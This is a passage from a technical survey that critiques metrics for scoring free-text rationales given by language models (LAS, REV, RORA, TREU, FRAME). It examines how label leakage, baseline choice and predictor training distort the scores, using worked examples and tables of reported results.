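Pruthi and colleagues also say it is unclear how averaging the two groups solves the problem of leakage. This objection is more fundamental than the one about small samples. In the leaking group, the predictor has access to the answer only when it reads the rationale, so the gap still includes the benefit of the leak. Holding leakage constant would require revealing the answer in both conditions, as happens when the rationale is compared with the answer alone. LAS limits the leaking group to half the score, but it doesn't separate the effect of the rationale's content from the effect of leakage within that group.

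Suppose that, in the example of 1,000 items, the predictor was right on 70 percent of the 900 items with leaking rationales when it didn't see the rationales. Replacing those rationales with bare statements of the answer raises the gap in the leaking group from 10 to 30 points and LAS from 0 to 10, although the new rationales contain no reasoning.

Chen and colleagues found evidence of this when they scored vacuous rationales on ECQA, which has higher-quality explanations than CoS-E for the same kind of commonsense questions. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, the vacuous rationale was "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator". LAS was quite high for these rationales, though human-written ones still scored highest. For this reason, their own metric, REV, uses a vacuous rationale as its baseline. LAS was also higher for a model that wrote its rationale before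 its answer than for one that wrote the answer first, while people who judged 230 items preferred the model that answered first.

Sia and colleagues tried a more direct test. They used a version of e-SNLI in which a picture replaces the first sentence, and they withheld most of the information from the model that wrote the explanations.

| What the explanation writer saw | LAS (points) |
|---|---|
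| Picture, sentence and label | 4.7 |
| Sentence only | −3.5 |
| Picture only | −6.3 |
| Label only | 6.8 |

A writer that sees only the label cannot explain anything about a particular picture or sentence, but its explanations scored highest. Sia and colleagues were promoting a rival metric, though, and they report no confidence intervals, so the 2-point lead over the fully informed writer could be noise. Even so, a metric that controlled for leakage should have scored the label-only explanations well below the others.

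The same failure occurs when researchers try to block leakage by hiding the labels. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tests explanations of text classifiers that list the concepts behind a class. To stop the predictor from relying on class names, the experimenters replaced names such as "surgeon" with codes such as Class_0. They then added a dummy method whose only "concept" was the real name of the class. This gave no information about how the classifier worked, but it beat every genuine concept method because the predictor could use it to work out what the codes stood for. Removing the names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve this, since the predictor could also infer them from synonyms. The paper recommends including such a dummy method in any comparison of this kind. For LAS, the equivalent is a set of rationales that state only the answer. If these score as well as the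 real rationales, a high score isn't evidence of reasoning.

### The rationale decides its own group

Researchers can safely split an experiment's items by something fixed beforehand, such as question length, but LAS splits them by how the predictor responds to the rationale, which is part of what the experiment is meant to measure. The causal diagram shows content and leakage as separate causes, but in "A girl is not a boy" the same words carry both. Holding leakage fixed therefore also removes part of the content's effect.

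The split can also create differences between groups that are unrelated to rationale quality. Suppose each rationale points to one of three options at random. Without the rationale, the predictor answers 70 percent of questions correctly. With the rationale, it adopts the option the rationale points to a fifth of the time and otherwise answers as before. A third of the rationales point to the target by luck and so count as leaking. Accuracy rises to 76 percent on their items and falls to 56 percent on the rest. The leaking rationales seem to help by 6 points and the non-leaking ones to harm by 14, although the same random process produced them all. LAS is −4, and the raw gap is about −7.

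The name "non-leaking" is therefore misleading, because the group includes both rationales that don't indicate an answer and rationales that point to a wrong one, such as "being able to use" in the question about when people buy more products. Such a group will tend to have a negative gap, so some of MT-RE's low score may come from this selection.

The groups can also differ in difficulty. Hase and colleagues found that ST-RE's rationales tended to leak on questions where the predictor could already guess the model's answer, which left little room to improve accuracy in the leaking group. Each source of rationales produces its own split, so two sources can receive different scores partly because they leak on different questions.

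Hase and colleagues tested whether their two-way split was too crude. They measured leakage by the probability the predictor gave to the target from the rationale alone, rather than only by whether it predicted the target. The raw probabilities were bunched just above one third, the level of chance, so the researchers first recalibrated them. They then divided the range into evenly spaced bins, using from 2 to 100 of them, computed the accuracy gap in each bin and averaged the gaps. LAS typically changed by less than 1 point, and the ranking of methods almost always stayed the same. They recommend repeating this check whenever possible, especially where the relationship between a rationale's effect and its leakage isn't linear.

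This is a good answer to the worry that the result depends on where the line between leaking and non-leaking falls, but it doesn't address the other objections. Bins with few items still count as much as bins with many, items in a high-leakage bin are still compared against a predictor that wasn't given the answer, and the rationale still determines its item's bin.

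## Can reasoning be scored apart from the stated answer?

LAS sorts rationales by whether they leak the answer, but one rationale can both state the answer and give good reasons for it. Two later metrics are designed to score only the reasons. REV gives the predictor the answer both with and without the rationale, so a rationale that states the answer doesn't raise its score by doing so. RORA trains the predictor to ignore the words that give the answer away. Both metrics measure the probability the predictor gives to the answer instead of counting correct predictions.

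### From correct answers to probabilities

The accuracy gap registers a rationale only if the predictor changes its choice. Suppose the predictor gives "have fun" a probability of 45 percent in the hamburger question, more than either other option, and the rationale raises this to 90 percent. The item scores 0, because the predictor picks "have fun" both times. A finer score is the rise in the logarithm of the target's probability:

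log gain = log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x)

Here x is the question, r is the rationale, and y is the target. Doubling the probability adds 0.69 to its natural logarithm. The table shows three items with invented probabilities.

| Target's probability without rationale | With rationale | Predictor's choice | Accuracy score | Log gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.90 | Right both times | 0 | +0.69 |
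| 0.05 | 0.30 | Wrong both times | 0 | +1.79 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | Wrong, then right | +1 | +0.04 |

The rationale in the last row barely moves the predictor, yet it is the only one that raises accuracy.

Item scores of 0 are common in practice. Chen and colleagues scored 250 rationales that GPT-3, an early large language model, had written for correct answers. Under LAS, 56 percent of them scored 0, and under RQ, 60 percent did. In 80 percent of cases, the sign of the REV score matched crowd workers' verdicts on whether the rationale supported the answer. However, the rationales were high-quality, so a metric that was always positive might also have matched most verdicts.

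Logarithms have their own drawback, because they put no limit on how much a single item can lose. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model answered "desk" to a question about where to find more than one desk drawer, but its rationale argued for an office, and the REV was −4.75. Offsetting that score would take about 15 items at +0.32, the score of a sound human-written rationale about eating hot dogs at a baseball stadium.

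### Information that a predictor can use

REV and RORA both build on conditional V-information, where V stands for a class of models, such as all the networks one could get by training T5. A model's uncertainty about the label is its average value of −log p(y), which is 0 if it always gives the correct label a probability of 1. The class's uncertainty is that of its best model:

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log f(y | x) for any model f in V

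Conditional V-information is the amount by which the rationale reduces this uncertainty:

I_V(R → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, R)

The restriction to a class of models matters because ordinary information theory assumes unlimited computation. An arithmetic problem already determines its answer, so a worked solution adds no information in the ordinary sense, though it can add a great deal for a small language model. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) illustrates this with encryption, where decrypting a text increases the information that a given reader can use.

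In theory, the average score can't be negative because the best model could always ignore the rationale, though a single item's score can be negative if its rationale favors a wrong answer. In practice, researchers train one network with rationales and one without, and treat each as the best in its class, although *Mecha-nudges for Machines* concedes that this isn't guaranteed for large models.

### Comparing a rationale with a vacuous one

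The plain log gain still rewards a bare statement of the answer. Chen and colleagues therefore compare a predictor that reads only a vacuous rationale b, which merely combines the question and answer, with one that also reads the real rationale:

REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

The predictors g and g′ are T5-Large networks trained on correct answers and human-written rationales. A rationale that only repeats b should score about 0. One that adds reasons for the answer should score above 0, and one that supports a different answer should score below 0.

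Chen and colleagues scored four sources of rationales on four datasets. One of the datasets, QuaRTz, was new to this line of work. Each of its questions has two options, and the rationale is a general statement about how one quantity affects another.

| REV | People | Model given the correct answer | Model, answer first | Model, rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.584 | 0.560 |
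| CoS-E | 0.242 | 0.405 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| QuaRTz | 1.392 | 1.370 | 1.345 | 1.017 |
| e-SNLI | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

On ECQA, crowd workers ranked the sources in the same order as REV. RQ and LAS both reversed the two sources on the right, whose REV scores differ by only 0.024. Agreement on the order of four averages is therefore weak evidence that REV matches human judgement, although REV's order stayed the same when Chen and colleagues tried three other networks as predictors.

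Knowledge-base sentences that contained the answer but were unrelated to the question averaged 0.26, compared with 1.14 for human-written rationales on the same items. "Bark is covering" scored −4.37 as an explanation of how dogs communicate. But "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43 for a question about where to put a car near a house, almost as high as the human rationale's 0.48.

REV also gives high scores to rationales for wrong answers, so GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA had similar average scores, 0.92 and 0.99, when they reasoned before answering commonsense questions, although GPT-3 answered 77 percent correctly and LaMDA only 59 percent. Both models mostly wrote reasoning that supported whatever answer they gave.

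### When the baseline already contains the answer

REV can only measure what the vacuous rationale, b, leaves uncertain. If g′ gives the answer a probability of 99 percent given b, no rationale can score above about 0.01. In e-SNLI, b states that one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or is unrelated to it, which determines the label. Chen and colleagues attribute the low e-SNLI scores to formulaic rationales such as "A implies B". They may be right, but good rationales would also have scored low against this baseline.

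The problem is different on multiple-choice questions, where the predictor reads the vacuous sentence without the question or its options and has to work out which words are the answer. Given the sentence about keeping mushrooms fresh in the refrigerator, it might produce "refrigerator" or "mushrooms". A rationale can then raise the score by helping to locate the answer in the sentence. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, found that repeating the question as the rationale earned a REV of 0.436, presumably on ECQA, where human-written rationales scored 0.284 in their tests. The predictor can compare the repeated question with the vacuous sentence and identify the words that were filled in.

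On QuaRTz, too, some of the gain probably came from identifying the answer's words. A predictor that gives two known options equal probability has an uncertainty of only 0.69, or 1 if the logarithms are in base 2, but the gain was 1.39.

### How RORA removes the leak

Jiang and colleagues keep the question as the baseline and try to take the leak out of the rationale. If R_L is the part of the rationale R that leaks the label, the quantity they want is

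I_V(R without R_L → Y | X)

In one example, the question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The rationale is "Chuck Norris is a person. Horses are bigger than people. People can ride horses", and a leaky version adds "The answer is True".

They find the leaking words by training a small model to predict the label from the rationale alone. For StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that each require several facts, they use FastText, a simple text classifier. They then calculate how much each word contributed to the model's predictions, average this over the dataset, and flag every word above a threshold. "True" would be flagged because it predicts the label wherever it appears.

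Next, a T5-Base network rewrites the flagged words. It has learned to fill gaps in a rationale given the question and label, so with the label "False" it tends to write "The answer is False". The researchers generate a version of the rationale for each possible label but leave the correct label in the training data unchanged. Words that don't depend on the label, such as "horses", mostly stay the same.

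Finally, another T5-Base network learns to predict the correct label from the question and rationale across all versions. Since "True" and "False" now appear equally often with either label, neither is a reliable clue. The training objective also contains a penalty from a technique called invariant risk minimisation:

loss = sum over versions of [average of −log p(y | x, r) + λ × penalty]

The penalty is large if making the network more or less confident overall would improve its predictions on one version. A network that relied on the word "True" would do better with more confidence where that word is correct and less where it is wrong, so the penalty discourages relying on that word. The weight λ was 10 in the main experiments.

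A separate network learns to answer from the question alone. The score compares the two networks on test items with their original, unedited rationales:

RORA = mean of [log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x)]

Deleting the flagged words would be simpler, but the gaps can hint at what was deleted. English negation changes the form of the verb, so a gap in "did ___ ride" suggests a missing "not". In pilot experiments, Jiang and colleagues found that models learned to use such hints.

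### The StrategyQA test

Jiang and colleagues built rationales whose relative quality was known in advance. A good metric should give human-collected facts about the same score whether or not they include "The answer is True". It should score both versions well above a rationale that only restates the question or only states the answer.

| | Facts | Facts plus answer | Restatement | Bare answer |
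|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA without its three steps | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |

Only RORA passed. LAS was undefined in two cases because every rationale leaked. RQ, the plain accuracy gap, rose by almost 27 points when the researchers added the answer to the facts. REV also favoured the bare answer, and its average for the facts was negative. True conditional V-information can't be negative, so the negative average must come from imperfect estimation.

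The row without the three steps is the plain log gain. If the bare answer removes all the predictor's uncertainty, that uncertainty was 0.673, close to the 0.69 of a coin toss. The facts removed 0.115 of it, which raises the typical probability of the correct answer from about 51 to 57 percent. The score also depends heavily on the predictor. With DeBERTa, a stronger network, the four RORA scores were 0.381, 0.348, 0.026 and 0.024. They follow the same pattern, but the score for the same facts is three times as high.

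On ECQA, RORA again scored the facts highest, at 1.30 without the answer and 1.33 with it, while the bare answer scored 0.025. The result for the restatement was less clear-cut, because its score of 0.325 was close to the 0.398 that RORA gave the human-written rationales in CoS-E. REV also passed this test, with scores of 0.284, 0.271, 0.013 and −0.010.

To compare the metrics with human judgement, Jiang and colleagues collected rationales from four language models for 229 StrategyQA questions. Three crowd workers rated each rationale −1 if it didn't support the answer, and otherwise from 0 to 3 for how much it added to the question and answer.

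| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | Flan-T5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.69 | 2.32 | 1.16 | 0.39 |
| RORA | 0.283 | 0.253 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
| RQ | 0.316 | 0.311 | 0.121 | 0.071 |
| LAS | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.084 | 0.027 |
| REV | −0.066 | −0.083 | −0.035 | −0.013 |

RQ produced the same order as people did, and so did the log gain without RORA's three steps. REV almost reversed that order. Jiang and colleagues consider RORA's scores closer to the human ones because RORA separates GPT-4 from GPT-3.5 more clearly. RQ does barely separate them, since its scores differ by 0.005, or about one question in 229, but clearer separation is a small advantage for a much more complicated method. RORA is clearly better than RQ only on the deliberately leaky rationales.

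For individual rationales, RORA scores had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings, and REV scores had a correlation of 0.05. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13 percent of the variation in the ratings, which is too little to judge a single rationale by its score. Jiang and colleagues do not report this correlation for RQ.

### Do small models find only the leaks?

RORA assumes that the small model is too weak to follow the reasoning, so any word it relies on is a shortcut. Jiang and colleagues therefore prefer a model with little training and little ability to use context. But a weak model can also rely on words that are real evidence. If most StrategyQA rationales that mention a date of death support the answer "False", FastText may flag "died" as a shortcut, even though the date is the reason for the answer. FastText can also miss a leak that depends on a combination of ordinary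 words, such as "a good time" in the hamburger rationale.

Flagging too many words does limited harm, because the rewriting network usually restores those that don't depend on the label. This doesn't hold for label-dependent words, such as "died" in the example.

The results also depend on two settings, the threshold for flagging words and λ. With DeBERTa as the predictor, the restatement's score fell to about 0 only as the threshold dropped from 0.1 to 0.01. When λ rose from 1 to 20, the scores for the facts with and without the answer converged, but above 100 the network began to ignore useful content as well and scores fell towards zero. A wide range in between works, but someone applying RORA to a new dataset would still need deliberately leaky rationales to find it.

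### Can the leak be separated from the reasoning?

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that leaking and non-leaking content are deeply entangled in natural language, as in "A girl is not a boy". Evidence from other tasks suggests that this is common. *READER* (2026) presents a system that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text and gives a rationale for its verdict. After the researchers removed the words "AI" and "human" from the rationales, a separate classifier could still recover the verdict with 99.8 percent accuracy. This is unsurprising, because a rationale that lists signs of machine writing is an argument for "AI".

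*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tests removing stated answers from the reasoning of models that answer questions about images. Writing out their reasoning made these models overconfident, so their confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were correct. Masking the answer wherever it appeared in the reasoning reversed much of this effect. On a scale where higher is better, the models scored 0.475 with the answer masked, compared with 0.498 when they hadn't reasoned. The paper suggests that the rest of the text still implied the answer. On maths problems, masking random words also did substantial harm, probably by breaking the calculation.

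### Should the conclusion earn any credit?

RORA gives no credit for stating the conclusion once the reasons are there. This makes sense for "The answer is True", which anyone could add to any rationale. It is less convincing when the conclusion is a step in the argument. The facts about Chuck Norris do not include that he could ride a horse. A reader who has trouble combining those facts would benefit from a sentence stating that he could, but the researchers use that sentence as a vacuous restatement. RORA therefore measures how much the premises help a predictor that can draw the conclusion itself.

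The position of the answer can help show whether the reasoning led to it or merely leaked it. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) classifies reasoning as "answer-first" if the correct answer appears in the first fifth of the text. On matched pairs, the share of answer-first reasoning rose by 20.8 points when models could see the answer while writing. An answer that appears only after a long derivation is at least more likely to result from it.

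A large jump in the probability of the correct answer is a poor way to tell a leaked answer from a decisive clue, because either can cause it. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) describes training a model to rewrite questions so that another model can solve them. To stop the rewriter from slipping in the answer, the training penalizes rewrites that make the correct answer too much easier to predict. Yet conditional V-information rises with the same kind of jump.

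### Newer measures

*Chart-RVR* (2025) still uses the plain log gain to score reasoning about charts, with a 72-billion-parameter model as the predictor and no correction for leakage. In the StrategyQA test, the plain log gain was highest when the rationale stated the answer, so a high score on charts could have the same cause.

Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, questions whether the correct answer's probability is the right measure. Language models wrote step-by-step solutions to competition maths problems, and a separate model, Qwen3-8B, estimated the answer after each step. The correct answer's probability didn't consistently distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, and it was often higher for the incorrect ones. Entropy, which measures how widely Qwen3-8B spread its probability over possible continuations, was more informative.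 It fell steadily in correct solutions and often stayed flat or rose in incorrect ones.

Lower entropy only means greater certainty, though, and *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) proves that entropy can fall without a valid answer becoming more probable. If a predictor moves from 60 percent on the correct option and 40 percent on the wrong one to 5 and 95 percent, its entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.20 nats, but it is now confident in the wrong option. A rationale that states an answer, right or wrong, would also lower entropy.

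Rationale length may be another confound. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.895 between the average length of rationales and their V-information across seven datasets. But five of the seven V-information values lie between −0.002 and 0.005, so the correlation depends largely on the other two.

*Dr. Free* (2026) extends the idea behind REV's baseline to the training of search agents, which look up information to answer questions. It scores a question by how much more probable the answer is given the full evidence than given the best of several shortcuts, such as evidence with a link missing. Using the best shortcut makes the test stricter than a comparison with one vacuous sentence, but the test covers only the shortcuts the researchers thought to include.

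*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gives weaker models progressively longer, unedited opening portions of a stronger model's reasoning and records how often the weaker models reach the correct answer. To check for leakage, it repeats the calculation using only portions that end before the correct answer first appears. The two rankings of 12 reasoning models agreed fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.839 and a range from 0.608 to 0.923. This suggests that leaked answers don't determine the ranking, but a rank correlation doesn't measure how much they raise the scores.

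Cutting the text off before the answer also requires finding the answer. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) uses a simple search for the correct number in competition maths, where every answer is an integer. The search can mistake an intermediate result for the answer if the two are equal. For multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, where a solution may paraphrase the answer, the paper uses a language model as the judge. The judge reports a leak only when the text explicitly states the complete answer, so reasoning that has ruled out every option but one would still count as leak-free.

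## How does the predictor's training change the score?

A predictor trained only on questions may handle an added rationale poorly, which can hide the value of a good rationale. A predictor trained with rationales may instead rely on them too much, a problem Hase and colleagues countered by hiding some of the texts during training. Either effect can change the accuracy gap even when the rationales stay the same.

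In *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023) measured both effects. They trained T5-Base networks on CoS-E v1.0 and ECQA, some with human-written rationales in the input and some without, and tested each network both ways. The table shows average accuracy over three training runs.

| Trained | Tested | CoS-E v1.0 (%) | ECQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without rationales | Without | 67.9 | 56.6 |
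| Without rationales | With | 66.4 | 68.4 |
| With rationales | Without | 63.4 | 36.0 |
| With rationales | With | 90.2 | 98.8 |

We can compute three different accuracy gaps from these figures:

| Gap | CoS-E v1.0 | ECQA |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained gap: give rationales to the network trained without them | −1.5 | +11.8 |
| Matched gap: compare the two networks, each tested as it was trained | +22.3 | +42.2 |
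| Removal gap: take rationales away from the network trained with them | +26.8 | +62.8 |

The same ECQA rationales therefore score 12, 42 or 63 points, depending on the predictor's training. The removal gap is the hardest to defend because its baseline is a network that relies on rationales and is tested without them. On ECQA without rationales, that network is 20 points less accurate than one trained to answer from the question alone. The matched gap uses a competent predictor in each condition but compares two different networks. The untrained gap measures how much rationales help a predictor that hasn't been trained to use them, as is the case for a current language model that makes predictions without any training on the task.

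### Adding two gaps together

Yao and colleagues propose a score called TREU, which is the sum of the matched gap and the untrained gap. If A(train, test) is accuracy under a given pair of conditions, then

TREU = [A(with, with) − A(without, without)] + [A(without, with) − A(without, without)]

The TREU paper calls the untrained gap "the Simulatability score" and presents TREU as an improvement on it. The name is misleading because Hase and colleagues and Wiegreffe and colleagues both trained their predictors with rationales. The matched gap is essentially Wiegreffe and colleagues' RQ, and the two papers report similar figures for human-written rationales.

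In a preliminary experiment, giving the network rationales as input raised its accuracy from 69.5 to 87.8 percent on CoS-E v1.0 and from 57.2 to 98.9 percent on ECQA. When the network instead had to generate the rationale along with its answer, accuracy fell to 64.6 and 51.3 percent. Yao and colleagues then scored five datasets, including ComVE, where the task is to identify which of two sentences goes against common sense. The last column shows the same calculation with BART, another text-generating network.

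| Dataset | T5 accuracy without rationales (%) | Matched gap | Untrained gap | TREU, T5 | TREU, BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 57.2 | +41.7 | +17.4 | 59.1 | 48.3 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 60.8 | +19.5 | +0.2 | 19.7 | 26.3 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 69.5 | +18.3 | −5.0 | 13.3 | 25.2 |
| e-SNLI | 90.7 | +7.4 | −23.1 | −15.7 | −14.0 |
| ComVE | 88.0 | +6.9 | −35.3 | −28.4 | −16.4 |

The CoS-E v1.0 rationales lowered the untrained network's accuracy and raised the trained network's. Yao and colleagues conclude that these rationales are useful to models even though people had criticised them as noisy.

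The TREU paper also stresses that TREU ranks the datasets identically with T5 and BART, whereas the untrained gap alone puts e-SNLI below ComVE with BART. This is a small advantage. With BART, only 1.1 points separate the two versions of CoS-E, and each has only about 1,000 test questions, so chance could reverse their order. A ranking can also be consistent for reasons unrelated to the rationales. Ranking the datasets by question-only accuracy, from lowest to highest, also gives the same order with T5 and BART, and that order differs from TREU's only in the last two places. TREU subtracts question-only accuracy twice, so it favours datasets with hard questions. It ranks e-SNLI below CoS-E v1.11, although the e-SNLI rationales removed about 80 percent of the trained network's errors and the CoS-E v1.11 rationales removed about 50 percent.

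Adding the gaps also hides their individual sizes. On e-SNLI, a gain of 7.4 points and a loss of 23.1 add up to a score of −15.7. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a negative score doesn't mean the rationales are useless, and they recommend examining the gaps separately. They traced much of the e-SNLI loss to the neutral label, on which both untrained networks lost more than 40 points of accuracy. They suspect that the cause is negation, as in "Not all advertisements are ad for beer". The trained networks could use the same rationales, so the text was readable.

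### Could leakage explain 98.9 percent?

TREU doesn't correct for label leakage, and the ECQA result looks like a case of it. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, people who saw only the rationale and the options picked the correct answer for 78 of 100 ECQA questions. If a network got all questions of this kind right and answered the rest with the 57.2 percent accuracy it had without rationales, it would score 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.572, or about 91 percent.

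A network may also use clues that people miss. Every ECQA rationale explains the correct option first and then rejects the others, so a network can learn to pick whichever option comes first. T5-Base, trained on ECQA rationales in their original order, scored 97.8 percent on rationales in that order but 76.3 percent when their sentences were shuffled. But shuffling doesn't remove the leak. A network trained on shuffled rationales still scored 96.6 percent on them, perhaps because a text that rejects four options by name leaves only the fifth.

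The predictor also learns suspiciously fast. Yao and colleagues needed only a tenth of the ECQA training data, about 760 questions, to reach 98.1 percent accuracy. They infer that training doesn't teach the predictor the knowledge in the explanations. It may instead be learning where to look for the answer, which would take few examples.

The ECQA rationales may still have useful content despite these results. In a separate study, people judged that 85.8 percent of them provided useful background knowledge. But a network that read only the question and the correct answer would presumably also score near 100 percent, so the matched gap could barely reflect that knowledge.

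### What the 5 percent result means

*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* tries to rule out leakage. Its main finding is that including only 5 percent of the rationales in training improves performance by 47.22 percent on CoS-E and 57.14 percent on ECQA. The abstract has two versions. The one listed with the 2022 conference paper reports that over 88 percent of CoS-E rationales add no background information, which matches the researchers' own count, while the other reports 93 percent. Both report the same performance gains.

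These gains are relative. In absolute terms, accuracy rose 19 points on CoS-E, from 40.68 to 59.89 percent, and 31 points on ECQA, from 54.95 to 86.35 percent. The CoS-E result covers only the 59 rationales that add background knowledge without leaking the answer, so 19 points is about 11 questions. The ECQA result covers the whole test set, with the sentences shuffled, so most of those rationales probably still leak the answer.

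The baseline is a bigger problem. The paper describes 40.68 percent as accuracy "without rationales", but its results table shows that this network was trained without rationales and then given them at test time. When given only the questions, it scored 57.0 percent over the full test set. Much of the improvement may therefore come from reversing the drop in accuracy caused by giving the network a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

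The results for different kinds of CoS-E rationale support this reading:

| CoS-E v1.11 rationales | Items | Untrained network (%) | Trained with 5% of rationales (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background, no leak | 59 | 40.7 | 59.9 |
| Background and leak | 82 | 46.3 | 87.4 |
| Leak only | 547 | 46.8 | 89.0 |
| Neither | 533 | 46.0 | 54.7 |

The untrained network scored between 41 and 47 percent whatever the rationales contained, even when they gave away the answer, so a score based on it would be almost useless for judging their quality. The rationales in the last row, such as "This word is most relevant", contain neither background nor the answer. Training still raised accuracy by almost 9 points there, presumably because the network learned to ignore them. If training brought the same benefit with the 59 informative rationales, it would account for nearly half of their 19-point gain.

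QuaRTz offers a cleaner test because its general statements don't leak the answer. A network trained without these statements was 70.9 percent accurate on questions alone, but only 38.3 percent accurate when the statements were added, which is worse than guessing between two options. Training with 5 percent of the statements raised accuracy with them to 67.9 percent. By the method used for the headline figures, that is a 77 percent improvement, but it is still below the 70.9 percent reached without any rationales. Training with statements on every question raised accuracy to 81.5 percent. The resulting matched gap of 10.6 points is good evidence that background knowledge can help without leakage, but achieving it required training on far more than 5 percent of the rationales.

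The untrained gap also varies between papers. On ECQA, Yao and colleagues found a gain of 17.4 points, while *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* found a loss of 3.7 with rationales in their original order. Both used T5-Base networks that answered about 57 percent of questions correctly without rationales. Yao and colleagues put the word "because" before each rationale, which may have helped the network interpret it, but the experiments may also have differed in other ways.

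### When the rationales come from a different writer

A predictor trained on rationales can still fail if the rationales it is given later come from a different source. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, trained BERT, a text-classification network, on human-written rationales and then gave it rationales generated by GPT-2, an early language model. They also trained BERT further on generated rationales.

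| Training | Test | ECQA accuracy (%) | e-SNLI accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | No rationales | 33.8 | 89.8 |
| Human | Human | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Human | Generated | 25.3 | 84.4 |
| Human, then generated | Generated | 46.0 | 86.6 |

On ECQA, the harder dataset, the generated rationales had a gap of −8.5 points with the predictor trained only on human rationales and +12.2 with the other. The first predictor's accuracy was close to the 20 percent expected from random guessing. The generated rationales did better when BERT's right-or-wrong judgements of each option were scored separately, with an F1 of 0.514, compared with 0.378 for the network without rationales.

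The extra training doesn't always help. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, T5-Base scored 44.6 percent when trained and tested on generated ECQA rationales, well below the 57.0 percent it achieved from questions alone. BERT scored a similar 46.0 percent with generated rationales, but they raised its score while lowering T5's, largely because BERT's baseline was much weaker.

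Kunz and colleagues also compared a generator that only wrote rationales with one that had also learned to answer the questions. Raters judged 28.5 percent of the first generator's ECQA rationales to be valid arguments, but only 10.7 percent of the second's. After training on each kind, BERT reached 46.0 percent accuracy with the first generator's rationales and 46.8 percent with the second's. Kunz and colleagues suggest that invented or off-topic content can still supply useful context.

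Another possible explanation is that a generator writes "is not a correct option" more often for options it would not choose. BERT could then learn to use the phrase as a sign of the generator's answer and ignore the reasons given. Either way, the gain from these rationales is not evidence that their reasoning was sound.

### Telling a model its own answer

*FRAME* proposes three tests for metrics of this kind. A good metric should give its highest score to a rationale that simply states the task model's answer. The score should change when the rationale's meaning changes, but not when only its wording does. Finally, the score for that answer-only rationale should stay stable as the task model's accuracy varies, a test that the pretrained predictors described earlier failed.

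On the test with the bare answer, the choice of predictor made an enormous difference:

| Predictor | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task model itself | −7.3 | −34.4 | −35.6 |
| Pretrained, then trained on gold labels | −1.7 | +17.9 | +21.2 |
| Pretrained, then trained on the task model's answers | +9.1 | +18.6 | +22.2 |
| Not pretrained, trained on the task model's answers | +54.8 | +23.8 | +23.5 |

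The task model can always predict its own answer from the question alone, so its gap can't be positive. When researchers added that answer to the input, the model gave a different answer on about a third of CoS-E questions. The added text supported the model's original answer, so the drop in accuracy must come from the unfamiliar format.

*FRAME* favours the predictor in the last row, which starts from random weights. This predictor did best on the tests involving the bare answer and the task model's accuracy, but predictors trained on gold labels were generally more sensitive to changes in meaning. Its scores are high partly because it lacks prior knowledge, which leaves more room to improve. *FRAME* reports a similar effect in people. Five annotators made predictions on 50 CoS-E questions, first in plain English and then in a cipher that replaced each letter with the next one in the alphabet.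 Stating the answer improved their predictions by about 52 points in English and 72 in cipher, although the estimate for English was very uncertain.

A network without pretraining may also reason less like the task model, as *FRAME* acknowledges. *FRAME* requires the bare answer to score highest, while REV and RORA are designed to give it no credit. No metric can do both, so passing *FRAME*'s tests doesn't show that a metric rewards reasoning.

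### Matching the amount of text

Training also complicates comparisons between different kinds of explanation. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares explanations that highlight single words in the input, pairs of words from different sentences, or pairs of phrases. Phrase pairs could score higher simply because they show the predictor more words.

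The researchers added single words or word pairs until each type of explanation reached the number of distinct words in the phrase explanations. They trained a separate predictor for each method of producing explanations, so that no predictor was tested on a format it hadn't been trained on, and another without explanations as the baseline. Every predictor had the same architecture as the task model, either BERT or BART.

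Phrase pairs helped most in 9 of 12 comparisons, raising F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, by up to 7.9 points. Because the word counts were equal, phrases probably didn't help more just by covering more text. But equal word counts don't show how much of the gain over the baseline came from choosing the right words. The researchers compared their explanations with randomly chosen words when measuring faithfulness and agreement with people, but they report no such comparison for the accuracy gap. Training a predictor on inputs with random words highlighted would show how much of the 7.9-point gain depends on which words are chosen.

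### Would any extra text have helped?

For free-text rationales, three kinds of control text can answer this question:

| Added text | What stays the same | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| The same rationale with its words shuffled | Length and vocabulary, including any stated answer | Most of the argument |
| A rationale from another item | Typical length, style and fluency | Relevance to the question |
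| Neutral text of equal length | Length | Relevant content and the usual style |

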